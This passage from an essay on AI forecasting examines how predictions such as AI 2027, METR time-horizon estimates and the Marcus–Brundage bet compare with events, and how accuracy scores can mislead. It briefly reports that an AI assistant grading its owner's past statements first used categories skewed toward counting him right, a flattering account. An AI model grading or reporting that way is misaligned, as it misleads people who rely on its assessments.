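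*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made enough detailed predictions to allow finer grading. The group compared them with events and estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised the estimate to about 75%.

Comparing the pace of progress with the predicted pace is more informative than counting hits and misses, because a count does not distinguish a development that came three months late from one that never came. In the scenario, AI can make a video game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027, 27 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would reach that point after 36 months, in April 2028, and at 65% it would do so in about September 2028. Either delay is small compared with the disagreement between the scenario and people who expect AGI around 2050.

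But the group graded its own work, and the early part of the scenario is a weak test of the rest, because the most dramatic events depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research. The economist Matthew Barnett expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about 2029, but doesn't expect the American economy to grow by more than 15% in any year up to then. He and the writers could therefore agree about most of the evidence so far and still disagree about what comes next.

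The title of AI 2027 can also mislead readers into treating 2027 as the writers' firm prediction, which is easier to refute than what they believed. When the scenario came out, their median date for an AI system that could replace the best programmers at a leading AI company was about 2028. By the end of 2025, Eli Lifland's median for a similar milestone was May 2031, and his median for superintelligence was July 2034.

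### Forecasts that expected too little

Some people who thought hard about AI progress still underestimated it. In 2022 Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AGI was near. The bet depended on whether AI would reach a list of milestones over the next few years. Both had conceded by the end of 2023.

Conceding early is good evidence that a forecaster takes a bet seriously. Besiroglu has since taken the other side of a similar question, betting the mathematician Daniel Litt in 2025 that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at a cost of no more than $100,000 each. He got 3 to 1 odds, so he breaks even on average if the chance of this is 25%.

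Forecasts of METR's time horizon have also been too low. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In September METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, or one working week. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who expects AI to progress quickly, had predicted in 2025 that the horizon would double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. At that rate, the horizon would grow from Astra's one week to two weeks by about March 2027.

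Taylor's collection includes one of her own mistakes in the same direction. In 2023 she set a puzzle that required a list of 20 words with an exact pattern of repetitions. She thought models might solve it by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people found easy. She marked this prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated reasoning models in particular.

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, but he didn't specify how often they had to succeed. He was right at a 50% success rate, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, but wrong at 80%, because METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes in May.

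Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and to predict too early a date for it to take over whole jobs. The same person can make both mistakes, which a single label such as "optimist" or "sceptic" would hide.

### How a good score can mislead

A forecaster's accuracy score can depend heavily on who grades the predictions. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. In a 2022 review of famous futurists, Luu checked an archived copy of the same list and put the figure at 7%. Graders can reasonably disagree about borderline cases, but with a gap this large, neither percentage is very informative without the verdict on each prediction.

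The available grades can also be biased. Daniel Miessler, a technology writer, had his AI assistant grade ten years of his statements about AI. According to the assistant's report, *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, the first version used ten categories, seven of which were kinds of being right. After readers noticed this, a revised version used five categories and gave no credit for predictions that were still open.

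Forecasters can also score well by making easy predictions. Luu scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, mainly because Caplan bets against extreme claims and makes very conservative predictions. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge only 50% but thought his record was better than that score suggests, because Yegge made harder predictions, had good reasons for them, and was roughly right even when the details were wrong.

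The Brier score does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a commentator makes five bold predictions and 95 trivial ones, all with 99% confidence, and only the bold ones fail. The average score is about 0.049, which looks excellent. A rival who gave the trivial predictions the same confidence but each bold one 50% would score 0.013. The commentator's poor judgement becomes obvious only when both people answer the same questions, or when the bold predictions are scored separately.

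Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by publishing a fixed list of predictions and later grading all of them. The annual *State of AI Report* does this with its predictions for the year ahead and has graded 69 of them. This keeps forecasters from overlooking their failures, but they can still choose easy questions or grade themselves generously.

Sceptics and optimists also accuse each other of changing the test. Marcus complains that companies weaken the definition of AGI to make it easier to announce. The blogger Scott Alexander made nearly the opposite complaint in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointing out that new models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

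Both men could be right, because a list of failed prompts doesn't test the underlying problem. Developers can train on the list once it is public, and even without that training a better model may happen to get those prompts right. Testing Marcus's point requires a method for producing new examples of the same kind, such as the templates that Apple's researchers used for arithmetic, and an error rate that he would accept as success.

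### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The December 2024 bet avoids several of these faults. It has a deadline of the end of 2027 and a panel that both sides accept. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage breaks even when his probability of winning, *p*, satisfies 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. The break-even point is the same if each would otherwise have given the same amount to a charity of his own choice.

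A 91% chance of winning requires high probabilities for the individual tasks. If all ten were equally likely and independent, each would need a probability of about 89%. But some are clearly harder than others, and even if AI were certain to do seven of them, Brundage would still need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or scientific discovery. For a 91% chance of at least one, each would need a probability of about 55%. In practice the tasks are not independent, because a system good enough to write a great novel would probably write a good screenplay too.

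The panel has until after 2027 to decide, so the table can only give the most relevant evidence by late 2026.

| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Not among the tasks that *2025 in AI predictions* credited to AI at the end of 2025 |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Perhaps achieved by the end of 2025, in the same assessment |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations | Models still hallucinate, and quality is for the judges |
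| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Strong results on ARC-AGI-3, but only in simple turn-based games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Software can check that a case exists, but persuasiveness is for the judges |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents still fail often when they repeat the same programming task |
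| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not demonstrated |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not demonstrated |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Not demonstrated; experts rejected both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test of research agents |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify | Not settled; the test requires success on 20 papers out of 20 |

The evidence on video games is probably the most favourable to Brundage. But the bet requires an AI that can learn almost any game, and the ARC-AGI-3 games have no fast action and little story.

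Whether AI has met a forecast about programming can depend on a single adjective, such as "bug-free". Luu reports that with a few minutes of his own time he had AI build a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns, with its own compiler. He thinks the whole project, which also included speeding up an existing search tool, would once have cost more than a million dollars. This suggests that AI can now write large programs from short instructions. But Luu is an expert, and he did not claim that the code was free of bugs, which even experienced human programmers can rarely promise.

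The mathematics task is equally strict. A system that converts 95% of papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and it would need to convert about 97% correctly to have an even chance. On this task and several others, Brundage could lose because AI is not reliable enough, even if it can do the work most of the time.

In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that before 2030 AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, and a 90% chance that it could formalise arbitrary proofs. Those questions had later deadlines than the bet, so a forecaster could accept both probabilities and still expect Brundage to lose because the last few abilities would not come until 2028 or 2029.

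Results from ordinary products are only a rough guide to the verdict, because developers may adapt a system to each task as long as they don't build ten completely separate systems. An agent that fails in a standard harness might succeed if skilled engineers spent ten weeks working on it.

The bet commits Marcus to a result that would count against his expectations. He and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. But the terms allow any kind of AI, so Marcus could lose because a neurosymbolic system succeeded and still claim that his theory had been right.
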